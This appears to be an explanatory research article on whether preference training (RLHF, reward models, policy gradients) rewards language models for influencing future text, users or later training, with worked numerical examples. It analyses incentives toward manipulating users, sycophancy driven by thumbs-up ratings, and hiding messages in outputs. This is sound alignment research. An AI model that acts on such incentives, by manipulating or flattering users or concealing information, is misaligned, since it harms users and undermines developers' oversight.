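# Whether preference-trained reward models give language models incentives over the future

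## What an incentive over the future is

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and it writes a chatbot's replies. Developers usually train one in two broad phases. First the model learns to predict existing text. Later it writes its own text, and a scoring system built from people's preferences gives some of that text a higher reward than the rest.

The text a model writes can affect the words that come after it, the user's reply, what the user goes on to believe, and the data that developers collect for the next model. An incentive over the future exists when the reward depends on one of these effects, so that training favours outputs that bring it about. Predicting a finished text creates no such incentive, because the prediction cannot change how the text continues. Researchers dispute whether preference training therefore makes models care about the future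 in any sense worth worrying about, and much depends on how a particular training run works.

### How preference training works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes a passage by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. The model is trained by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would alter a measure of error called the loss. It then shifts all the numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process many times. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

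A language model pretrained on a large body of internet text predicts text fluently but often fails to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described what became the standard remedy. The researchers started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 other prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

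From such pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual formula, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the response the labeller chose, $y_r$ for the one the labeller rejected, and $r_\theta$ for the score. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers $y_c$ is

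$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability $P$ depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log P$ over all the pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the other's. The score is therefore an estimate of a human verdict. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, describes its reward model as predicting the log odds that a summary is the better one "as judged by our labelers".

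The last step of the InstructGPT recipe needs no new human labels. The model receives a prompt and writes a response, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and reward, then makes high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the language model a policy when it plays this part, because they are treating it as a chooser of outputs. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective is

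$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and $D$ is the collection of prompts. The notation $y\sim\pi$ means that the policy itself generates the text being scored, unlike in pretraining.

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the policy makes a response ten times as probable as the starting model did, the penalty for that response is about $2.3\beta$. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the same penalty, partly to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are valid. The penalty does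 not depend on why a response became more probable, so a better argument and a more flattering one receive the same penalty if the policy has raised their probabilities by the same factor. The penalty can therefore limit how far the policy moves towards a rewarded effect, but the effect is still rewarded.

Training has become more complex since InstructGPT. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of training, and developers combine preference scores with rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Some also train several specialist models, then merge their skills into one. Preference scores can come from users as well as hired labellers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anyone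 judging a current model has to examine each training stage and reward signal separately, because one stage can create an incentive over the future even if another does not.

### Incentive, intent and behaviour

Under the definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), an incentive for a behaviour exists if that behaviour increases the reward, or decreases the loss, that a system receives during training. One can apply this definition to a training plan before the run begins.

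Not every incentive a model has is an incentive over the future. Novels contain manipulative dialogue, and a model in pretraining lowers its loss by predicting that dialogue well, so it has an incentive to reproduce manipulation where the text calls for it. But the loss doesn't depend on how the output affects a reader. A model has an incentive over the future only if its output changes something and that change affects the reward.

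Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentives from intent. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure this. Incentives also differ from behaviour. A system may never do what its training rewards, because it had too little data or training, is too small, or got stuck on a mediocre solution during training. A system can also do something harmful by accident, for instance while trying random actions.

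Incentives are worth studying even though they neither guarantee a behaviour nor are necessary for it. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice, and developers can change a training set-up more directly than an intent they cannot measure. That expectation is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is enough to make the training set-up the sensible place to begin.

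### Tracing a path from output to reward

The usual tool for finding incentives is the causal influence diagram. It shows the system's choice as a square, its reward as a diamond, and the other relevant facts as circles. An arrow from one item to another means that the first directly affects the second, except that an arrow into the square shows what the system knows when it chooses.

In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues define an incentive to control something as a means to reward. Suppose a system's choice could affect the reward only through some item X, with everything else left as it was. If that influence would change the expected reward under every optimal policy, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" on X. They prove that a diagram with a single choice admits such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the choice through X to the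 reward.

If a chatbot's reward is the rating a user gives after reading its reply, the diagram has arrows from the reply to the user's mood and from the mood to the rating, so it admits an incentive to control the user's mood. If a fixed reward model scores the text of the reply instead, the reply may cheer or upset the user just as much, but no arrow leads from that user's mood to the score. The mood is then a side effect, which the definition leaves out. How the reward model acquired its standards, including whether labellers' moods influenced them, is a separate question. Everitt and colleagues break the path in a similar way in their example of a recommender system.

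If the diagram is right and has no path through X, the system has no incentive to control X. If there is a path, the diagram only "admits" an incentive, meaning that some set of quantities consistent with the arrows would produce one. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and its effect in the actual system might be tiny. Carroll and colleagues point to two factors that affect its strength: how easily the system can influence people, and how long a period the training optimises over.

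Drawing the diagram also takes judgement. It may be unclear where a person's beliefs end and their preferences begin, or whether to treat a response as one choice or as hundreds of separate token choices. Everitt and colleagues mention a known way to handle the second problem, which is to fix the policy for all later choices and analyse the one that remains. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no existing work had applied these diagrams to language models, so anyone using them for RLHF is extending a method that its inventors illustrated on simpler systems.

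### Which system has the incentive

A definition of agency helps to separate "training rewards this" from "the model wants this", two claims that are easy to confuse. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it intended only 75% of the time. It therefore finds the cheese 70% of the time if it tries to go right and 30% if it tries to go left. If the mouse learns that someone has made the cheese more likely to be on the left, it tries to go left instead. The mouse is an agent because it adapts in this way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent,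 because it doesn't adapt when the pipe gets wider.

Applying the definition to machine learning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but, in general, not the trained policy. A trained policy is frozen, so if the consequences of its actions change, it will generally carry on as before, whereas the training process would have produced a different policy. The distinction is less clear for language models, because a frozen model can read in its prompt that its actions now have different consequences and may respond differently. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model does so.

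A plausible diagram can lead readers to miss an incentive, as the same researchers show in a forum post also titled *Discovering Agents*. Some reinforcement learning systems pair an actor, which picks actions, with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. A diagram that fails to treat the actor as a chooser leads to the conclusion that the system is not trying to influence the world or its reward, when it is trying to influence both. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised the case as a reason to doubt this kind of analysis. It matters for RLHF because the algorithm behind InstructGPT also trains a network to predict reward alongside the policy. It is safer to draw the choice of the whole policy as the single decision, which Everitt and colleagues' framework permits.

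One commenter on the forum post objected that "agent" is a loaded word and that few readers would think of a system together with its creation process as an agent. This is a fair complaint about vocabulary, but it doesn't change the practical point that an incentive belongs first to the training process and that a claim about the finished model needs separate evidence.

### Four things an output can affect

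"The future" covers several different things, and a training set-up can reward influence over one of them and ignore the others.

| What the output affects | Example | Question about the training |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the same response | An opening sentence commits the model to an argument it can finish well | Does the score for the whole response also reward the early words that led to it? |
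| The rest of the conversation | A reply ends with a question that draws the user into another turn | Do rewards from later turns count towards the earlier reply? |
| The person afterwards | A user comes away surer of a wrong answer | Does the reward depend on what a person believes, feels or does after reading? |
| Later training | Users give a flattering style more thumbs-up ratings, and developers train on the ratings | Do outputs change the next round's data or reward model, or the choice of which model to release? |

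The answers depend on the length of an episode, the stretch of interaction over which training adds up rewards. In InstructGPT's training, an episode was one prompt and one response. It ended when the reward was given, so it never included a user's next message. Lambert describes this as the standard arrangement, in which the model's response does not determine the next prompt, though developers can also treat several turns as one longer episode.

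A model's outputs can influence which model comes next, even when training episodes are too short to include that influence. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can keep repeating the last two steps of training, collecting comparisons on the current best policy and fitting a new reward model to them. Ziegler and colleagues did this within a single run, retraining the reward model 19 times after the first fit when they collected labels during training. OpenAI also tests candidate models on a small number of users before release and considers their reactions when deciding whether to launch.

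Someone who has to judge a particular training set-up can work through it in this order:

1. Check what the training loss takes as given, and in particular whether the text comes from a fixed collection or from the model.
2. Trace how the score for a response reaches its earlier words.
3. Decide whether credit that stays within one response is a concern.
4. Ask what the preference labels measure: the text itself, or a person's reaction to it.
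5. Follow the credit through a conversation, if episodes last longer than one reply.
6. Look for effects that return through retraining and through the choice of which model to release.
7. Test whether the trained model acts on any incentive that the earlier steps have turned up.
8. Choose a remedy, and count what it costs in usefulness.

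## Check what the training loss takes as given

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts a model to maximize the probability it gives to existing text. When the model predicts a word, the loss takes all the earlier words of that text as given, whatever the model would have written in their place. The model therefore cannot lower its loss by steering the text towards something easier to predict. The formula for the loss shows whether a training stage has this property.

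### The loss at each position

Let $x_1,\dots,x_T$ be the tokens of a text drawn from a fixed collection $D$, and let $x_{<i}$ stand for all the tokens before position $i$. The model's internal numbers, or parameters, are $\theta$, and $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability it gives to the token that really came next. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\,\sum_{i=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

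Each position adds one term to the loss, and that term is small if the model gave the true token a high probability. The context $x_{<i}$ always comes from the text. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 90% and the text says "dog", the mistake adds to the loss only at that position, and the model then predicts the next word from a context that contains "dog".

Researchers call this arrangement teacher forcing. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) warn against confusing it with what happens when someone uses the model. In use, the model adds each token it picks to its own context, so an early choice affects what it writes later, and teacher forcing doesn't measure that effect.

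In the formula, the parameters $\theta$ appear only inside the logarithm, so changing them changes the model's probabilities but not the texts in the average. In the RLHF objective, changing the parameters also changes those texts. All positions share the same parameters, so one training step can alter many predictions, but the word a prediction would have produced never affects a later term.

The best prediction at each position follows from this. Write $q$ for the frequencies with which different tokens follow a given context in the data, and $H(q)$ for the entropy of $q$, the part of the loss that no predictor can avoid. The expected loss in that context is

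$$H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The second part is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies exactly. Any mismatch raises the loss, even one that would make the rest of the text easier to predict.

### A two-word example

Suppose every text in the data has two words. The first is A or B, equally often. After A the second word is always the same, and after B it is one of four words, equally likely. A model with an incentive to make texts easier to predict would favor texts that start with A.

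The best model gives A a probability of 0.5. Its loss on the first word is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats (the unit of loss for natural logarithms). Its loss on the second word is zero after A and $\ln 4 = 1.386$ after B, which averages to 0.693, so the average total loss is 1.386 nats.

Now suppose the model raises the probability of A to 0.9 to make the future more predictable. Half the texts still start with B, so the second word is exactly as hard to predict as before. The average loss on the first word goes up, because the model now gives B a low probability and the loss is large whenever B turns up.

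| | A has probability 0.5 | A has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first word | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| Loss on the second word, with contexts from the data | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Total training loss | 1.386 | 1.897 |
| Loss on the second word, if contexts came from the model | 0.693 | 0.139 |

The last row describes a different kind of training, in which the model's own first word becomes the context and the second word follows by the same rule as in the data. If the model gave A a probability of 0.9, only one text in ten would start with B, and the loss on the second word would fall from 0.693 to 0.139. If training added this to the ordinary loss on the first word, the total would be 1.343, below the honest model's 1.386. The best probability for A would be about 0.76. A model trained this way would overstate how often A occurs because that would reduce its loss on the second word.

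### Three kinds of short-sightedness

People often call next-token prediction "myopic". *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) distinguishes three properties the word can refer to. A system may not think ahead at all. It may think ahead, but use computation only for its next prediction. Or it may choose its outputs without regard to their effects, which janus calls consequence-blindness. Maximum-likelihood training encourages only this third property.

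Thinking ahead lowers the loss whenever the next word depends on something later. A chess player picks a move by considering the possible replies, so a model predicting moves from game records does better if it also computes those replies.

This can look a lot like steering. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on a word the model has not yet written. The 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" correctly, while the two smallest models always wrote "a", the more common article. The researchers found features (patterns of internal activity) in the larger model that represented "accountant" before it had written the article. Switching those features off made the model get "an" wrong more often.

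The training loss rewards a model for writing "an" before "accountant" simply because human writers put "an" there. Those writers had planned their sentences, and a good predictor has to reproduce the results, which can make it seem to be arranging its own future. This behaviour does not depend on preference training, since at 1.7 billion parameters and above, models that had only been pretrained had slightly better recall of "an" than the instruction-tuned versions.

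Planning over longer stretches was rare in these models. When Hanna and Ameisen had them finish rhyming couplets, the larger ones often selected a rhyme sound in advance but showed little sign of building the line toward it. The researchers note that earlier work had found Claude 3.5 Haiku building a line toward the word "rabbit". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the coming rhyme becomes easier to read at the line break as models grow. This is weaker evidence of planning, since a model can hold information without using it.

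Teacher forcing may itself discourage planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model which fails to choose "an" receives it anyway from the training text, so it never has to continue from its mistake. In a task built by Bachmann and Nagarajan, the model sees a map in which several paths lead out from a central point, and it must write down the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because each later point has a single onward connection, and a model that can see the true path so far only has to look up the next link. Models trained with teacher forcing learned the lookup but failed at the first step, even on new maps of the kind they had trained on. But in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on the same kind of loss did encode information about distant tokens in a path-finding task that required it.

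### Why foresight pays and steering does not

Spending computation on later predictions is different from thinking ahead, and results from how the network is built. Most language models are transformers, which compute a set of internal numbers called activations at each position. Through a mechanism called attention, the computation at later positions can use the activations from earlier ones. Gradient descent follows the same connections backwards, so it adjusts the computation at position 5 partly to reduce the loss at position 20.

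In janus's example, a model given "The Eiffel Tower" starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". The facts are useful only if a later word depends on them.

The researcher Caspar Oesterheld showed the difference between this and steering with a small model, in a comment on janus's post. The data consist of triplets $(x, z_1, z_2)$, and the task is to predict $z_1$ from $x$ and then $z_2$ from $x$ and $z_1$. There are three components:

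- $f$ reads $x$ and produces an internal summary $y$.
- $g_1$ reads $y$ and predicts $z_1$.
- $g_2$ reads $y$ and the true $z_1$, and predicts $z_2$.

The error on $z_1$ trains $f$ and $g_1$, and the error on $z_2$ trains $f$ and $g_2$.

Both predictions depend on $f$, so if $f$ has limited capacity, it may leave out something that would help with $z_1$ to make room for something that helps more with $z_2$. Another researcher, David Krueger, asked whether this would happen with unlimited capacity, and Oesterheld answered that it would not.

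This training gives no incentive to distort the prediction of $z_1$. Suppose, as in the A and B example, that $z_2$ is always 0 when $z_1$ is 0, and hard to predict when $z_1$ is 1. Predicting 0 for $z_1$ more often wouldn't make $z_2$ easier to predict, because $g_2$ reads the true $z_1$.

Oesterheld also considers a subtler trick, in which the first output carries a hidden message. Let $z_1$ be the $x$-th Fibonacci number and $z_2$ the next one, and suppose $g_1$ can compute such numbers but $g_2$ is too small to. For $x=10$, the answers are 55 and 89, and $g_1$ could output 55.0000000000034, hiding the previous number, 34, in the decimals so that $g_2$ only has to add 34 and 55. Training would remove the extra digits, since they make the prediction of $z_1$ less accurate and $g_2$ never receives them.

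The conclusion would change if $g_2$ read the prediction of $g_1$ during training and the error on $z_2$ could flow back through it. Training would then push $f$ to make $g_1$ produce something useful to $g_2$. A real language model uses the same parameters for every prediction, so it has no separate $g_1$ that ignores later errors. Its training is consequence-blind because the context is the true text, which is therefore the condition to verify.

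### How much computation goes to later predictions

A model's activations can contain information about later words even if the model did not prepare it for later use. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give two explanations for why such information is there. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help later, even though it is useless now. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the present word happens to help with later ones too.

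To tell them apart, the researchers split up the training signal. Write $\theta_i$ for the parameters as used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the expected loss at position $j$. The full gradient is

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the present prediction, and those with $j>i$ encourage the model to prepare for later ones. Wu and colleagues drop the terms with $j>i$ in what they call myopic training. If the resulting model does much worse than a normally trained one, pre-caching matters. In both kinds of training, none of the terms passes through words that the model chose.

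They first tried a task designed to require preparation. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a random bit that equals 1 with probability $p$. If the bit is 0, the correct output is $x_n$. If it is 1, the correct output is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers. A small network cannot easily compute ten sines at once when the sum is needed, so it helps to compute each one as its number arrives, even though this doesn't help with the current answer.

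| Probability $p$ that the sum is needed | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with normal training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Error with myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing. Normal training worked even at $p=0.01$, where about 90% of the sines are never needed. Probes of the activations confirmed that the normally trained networks computed each sine in advance.

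The difference was much smaller on ordinary language. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The average loss per token was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could not read earlier positions. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation at this size. In another test, a network received its information about earlier positions from the normal model and used all its own computation to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the normal model's, so preparing for future tokens reduced the normal model's accuracy on the next token very little.

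The difference grew with size when Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had already had normal pretraining, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2. Informal experiments at the AI safety company Conjecture found a similar pattern. According to janus, the team trained four normal and four myopic transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that myopia worsened performance only minimally in the smallest model and more as size increased. The team published no figures, and janus asks readers not to treat the runs as strong evidence.

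A follow-up, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), found that myopic training increased the loss far more in tiny models trained on simple children's stories, from 2.53 to 3.29. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models hardly pre-cache. A difference in method may explain part of the discrepancy. Wu and colleagues let later errors train the weights that convert earlier activations into a form attention can read, and blocked the signal beyond that point. Rofin and colleagues blocked it before it reached those weights, which leaves the model less able to learn what to pass on. The text and the size of the models also differed.

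Rofin and colleagues describe another way a model can acquire information it doesn't yet need, which they call circuit sharing. Since all positions share parameters, something the model learns because it helps at one position will also appear at others, even where it has no use. In a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, both pre-caching and circuit sharing helped it represent squares that had no bearing on the next move.

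They also examined Gemma 2, Google's 2-billion-parameter language model. They measured how much removing each of many features disturbed later predictions compared with the next one. The features that mattered most for later predictions tended to concern code and other formal text, but they were less useful than other features for reading off the next few tokens. Information about upcoming words thus seems to come mostly from breadcrumbs, even in a model that also pre-computes things for later use.

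The trade-off in Oesterheld's component $f$ has also shown up in practice. Some developers train models to predict several future tokens at once. *LightMTP* (2026) compared methods of doing this and found that, at the size tested, encoding more about future tokens eventually made next-token predictions worse. This kind of training explicitly rewards looking further ahead, but it is also consequence-blind because the extra targets still come from the training text.

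### Text by goal-seeking authors

A model can write text that pursues a goal even if its loss never rewarded the text's effects. For example, it can reproduce manipulative dialogue from novels. According to janus, a consequence-blind predictor of power-seeking people will predict power-seeking actions, but those actions serve the simulated person, not the predictor. This distinction matters for explaining the behaviour and for changing it, but it may matter much less to the people affected. If a developer connects the model to email or a bank account, a convincing imitation of a manipulative author can do the same damage as a real one.

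The form of the loss also doesn't determine what goes on inside a trained model. Both janus and Oesterheld accept that training on a short-sighted objective could produce a model that is not short-sighted, such as one that understands its situation and has its own aims. The loss would not have rewarded those aims as such, but it would not necessarily have removed them either. Consequence-blindness is a property of the training, and it holds only while the training text is independent of the model. That assumption weakens once earlier models have written some of the data.

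### Other stages that use the same loss

Supervised fine-tuning changes the data and keeps the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan in fact write their definition for a prompt $p$ followed by a correct response $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(p,r)\sim D}\left[\,\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid p, r_{<i})\right]$$

Training maximises this quantity, which is the same as minimising the loss. The earlier words of the response, $r_{<i}$, are again the true ones. So when InstructGPT's developers trained it on responses written by contractors, it had no incentive to open a reply in a way that would make the rest easier. A 2023 survey, *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, found that almost all the instruction-following methods it covered used this loss, apart from those based on human feedback. The name of a training stage still isn't enough to establish whether it creates such an incentive, because developers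 can also fine-tune on the model's own high-scoring responses, and selecting by score can favour an opening because of what it led to.

The word "pretraining" can mislead in the same way. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reads a passage from an ordinary text collection, writes out its reasoning, and predicts the next token. It receives a reward if the prediction matches the text. *RLP* (2025) describes a similar method, in which the reward is how much writing a thought first raises the probability of the true next token.

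In both methods, the model writes the reasoning, and training rewards that reasoning for its effect on what the model predicts afterwards. This gives the model a narrow incentive over the future, which covers only the prediction that follows each piece of reasoning, because the next context comes from the text collection again.

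## Trace how a response's score reaches its earlier words

Reinforcement learning uses the score for a whole response to raise or lower the probability of every word in it, including the first. Unlike maximum-likelihood training on existing text, it therefore gives an early word credit for the later words it led to, whatever the reward model measures.

### From one score to every word

Leave the KL penalty aside for now. Training tries to maximise the expected score

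$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\Big]$$

The reward model $r$ is fixed, so the parameters $\theta$ can change $J$ only by changing which responses the policy writes. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, but the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns the gradient of the sum into an average over responses that the policy actually samples. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which gives

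$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

This is the policy gradient, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives step by step. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm based on it, samples responses and averages the expression in brackets over them.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares this formula with the gradient for supervised fine-tuning. Both contain the term $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which makes a text more probable. In the policy gradient, however, the policy generates the contexts $y_{<t}$ itself, and each text is weighted by its score instead of by 1.

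The formula gives every token in a response the same weight, but a token's average weight depends on where it tends to lead. Hold the response fixed up to token $t$ and average over everything the policy might write next. The score then becomes

$$Q(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\mid x,y_{\le t}\big]$$

and one can replace $r(x,y)$ with $Q(x,y_{\le t})$ in the gradient without changing its value. On average, then, training favours a word to the extent that the policy's own continuations of it score well.

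### The two-word example with a reward

Suppose a model has learned the texts from the earlier example, where A and B are equally common openings. The opening A is always followed by the same word, and B is followed by one of four equally likely words. Now a reward model gives a score of 1 to the word after A and to one of the four words after B. It gives 0 to the other three words and no reward for the opening itself.

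The expected score is still 1 after A and 0.25 after B, with an average of 0.625. The policy gradient therefore raises the probability of A, whereas maximum-likelihood training on the same texts would leave it at 0.5.

Write $p$ for the probability of A and $q$ for the probability of choosing the scoring word after B. The expected score is

$$J=p+(1-p)\,q$$

This equals 1 if the policy always opens with A. It also equals 1 if $q=1$, whatever the value of $p$, because the policy also chooses the word after B. A's lead over B is $1-q$, which starts at 0.75 and shrinks to zero as the policy learns to finish B properly. So the reward discourages an opening only while the policy doesn't finish it well.

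The weakness may last, though, because the policy is trained only on contexts it produces. The gradient on $q$ contains the factor $1-p$, so a policy that has moved towards A gets less training on how to finish B. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) saw a related effect in a similarly small experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to complete the words "This man is a" with up to two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward model. Standard reinforcement learning quickly made offensive completions rarer, then made little further progress because the policy hardly ever wrote one and so received few direct corrections.

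### What baselines and critics change

A single sampled score is a noisy guide to whether a word was a good choice. Developers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score. If the baseline depends only on the prompt and the earlier words, it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla 1=0$$

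Here $s$ stands for the prompt and the response so far, and $a$ for a possible next word.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their mean score from each response's score. Every word in a response gets the same weight. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, instead trains a critic to predict an unfinished response's final score. *OPPO* (2026) describes the ideal credit for a word as the change in that prediction when the language model adds the word.

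The table shows both kinds of credit in the example before any training, with an exact critic and an exact average as the baseline.

| Sampled text | Probability | Response-level baseline: opening, second word | Critic: opening, second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the only word that follows it | 0.5 | +0.375, +0.375 | +0.375, 0 |
| B, then the scoring word | 0.125 | +0.375, +0.375 | −0.375, +0.75 |
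| B, then one of the other words | 0.375 | −0.625, −0.625 | −0.375, −0.25 |

With the response-level baseline, B gets positive credit whenever the ending scores. That happens only a quarter of the time, so B's average credit is $0.25\times0.375-0.75\times0.625=-0.375$. The critic assigns B this same credit in every case, so its signal is less noisy.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call GRPO's uniform weighting a credit assignment failure because a filler word gets as much credit as a decisive step in the reasoning. That is true within any one response. But over many responses, a filler word that makes no difference appears in good and bad answers alike, so its credit averages out, while an opening that leads to better endings keeps its credit. *Back to Basics* (2024) went further and treated the whole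 response as a single action. Its REINFORCE-style training beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, depending on the dataset and model. Early words can therefore receive credit even without a critic.

GRPO departs slightly from the proof above because the group mean includes the response's own score. With $G$ responses in the group, this multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$ but doesn't change its direction. Lambert describes a variant that avoids this scaling by computing each response's baseline from only the other responses.

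The discount factor $\gamma$ is one of two settings that can limit how far back the credit reaches. It multiplies a word's credit by $\gamma$ for every token between the word and the reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, a word 300 tokens before the end would get about 5% of the score. Ziegler and colleagues used $\gamma=1$, which applies no discount and remains a common choice for language models.

The other setting, $\lambda$, is part of the method PPO commonly uses to turn a critic's estimates into credit. At $\lambda=1$, each word's credit is the final score minus the critic's estimate before that word. At lower values, more of the credit for a word far from the end comes from changes in the critic's estimates along the way. If a poor critic's estimate never changed during the response, a word 50 tokens from the end would get about 8% as much credit at $\lambda=0.95$ as it would get at $\lambda=1$.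 With an exact critic, it would get all of that credit on average. Judging a training set-up therefore requires knowing both values and how good the critic is.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

With the KL penalty included, there is an exact formula for the best possible policy. Take one prompt and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the RLHF objective gives

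$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the starting model with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain this in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

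In the example, if the penalty has weight $\beta=0.5$, a text that scores 1 gets a factor of $e^2\approx7.39$, and a text that scores 0 gets a factor of 1.

| Text | Starting probability | After multiplying by the factor | Divided by the total, 4.993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the only word that follows it | 0.5 | 3.695 | 0.740 |
| B, then the scoring word | 0.125 | 0.924 | 0.185 |
| B, then one of the other words | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.075 |

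The probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.74, and the probability of the scoring word after B rises from 0.25 to $0.185/0.260=0.71$. Both scoring texts become 1.48 times as probable, so the formula does not inherently favor A. A gains because every text that begins with it scores, while only a quarter of those that begin with B do.

The same optimum has a word-by-word form, for which Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives a proof. Let $F(s)$ be the value of a partial response $s$:

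$$F(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid s\big],\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(F(sa)-F(s))/\beta}$$

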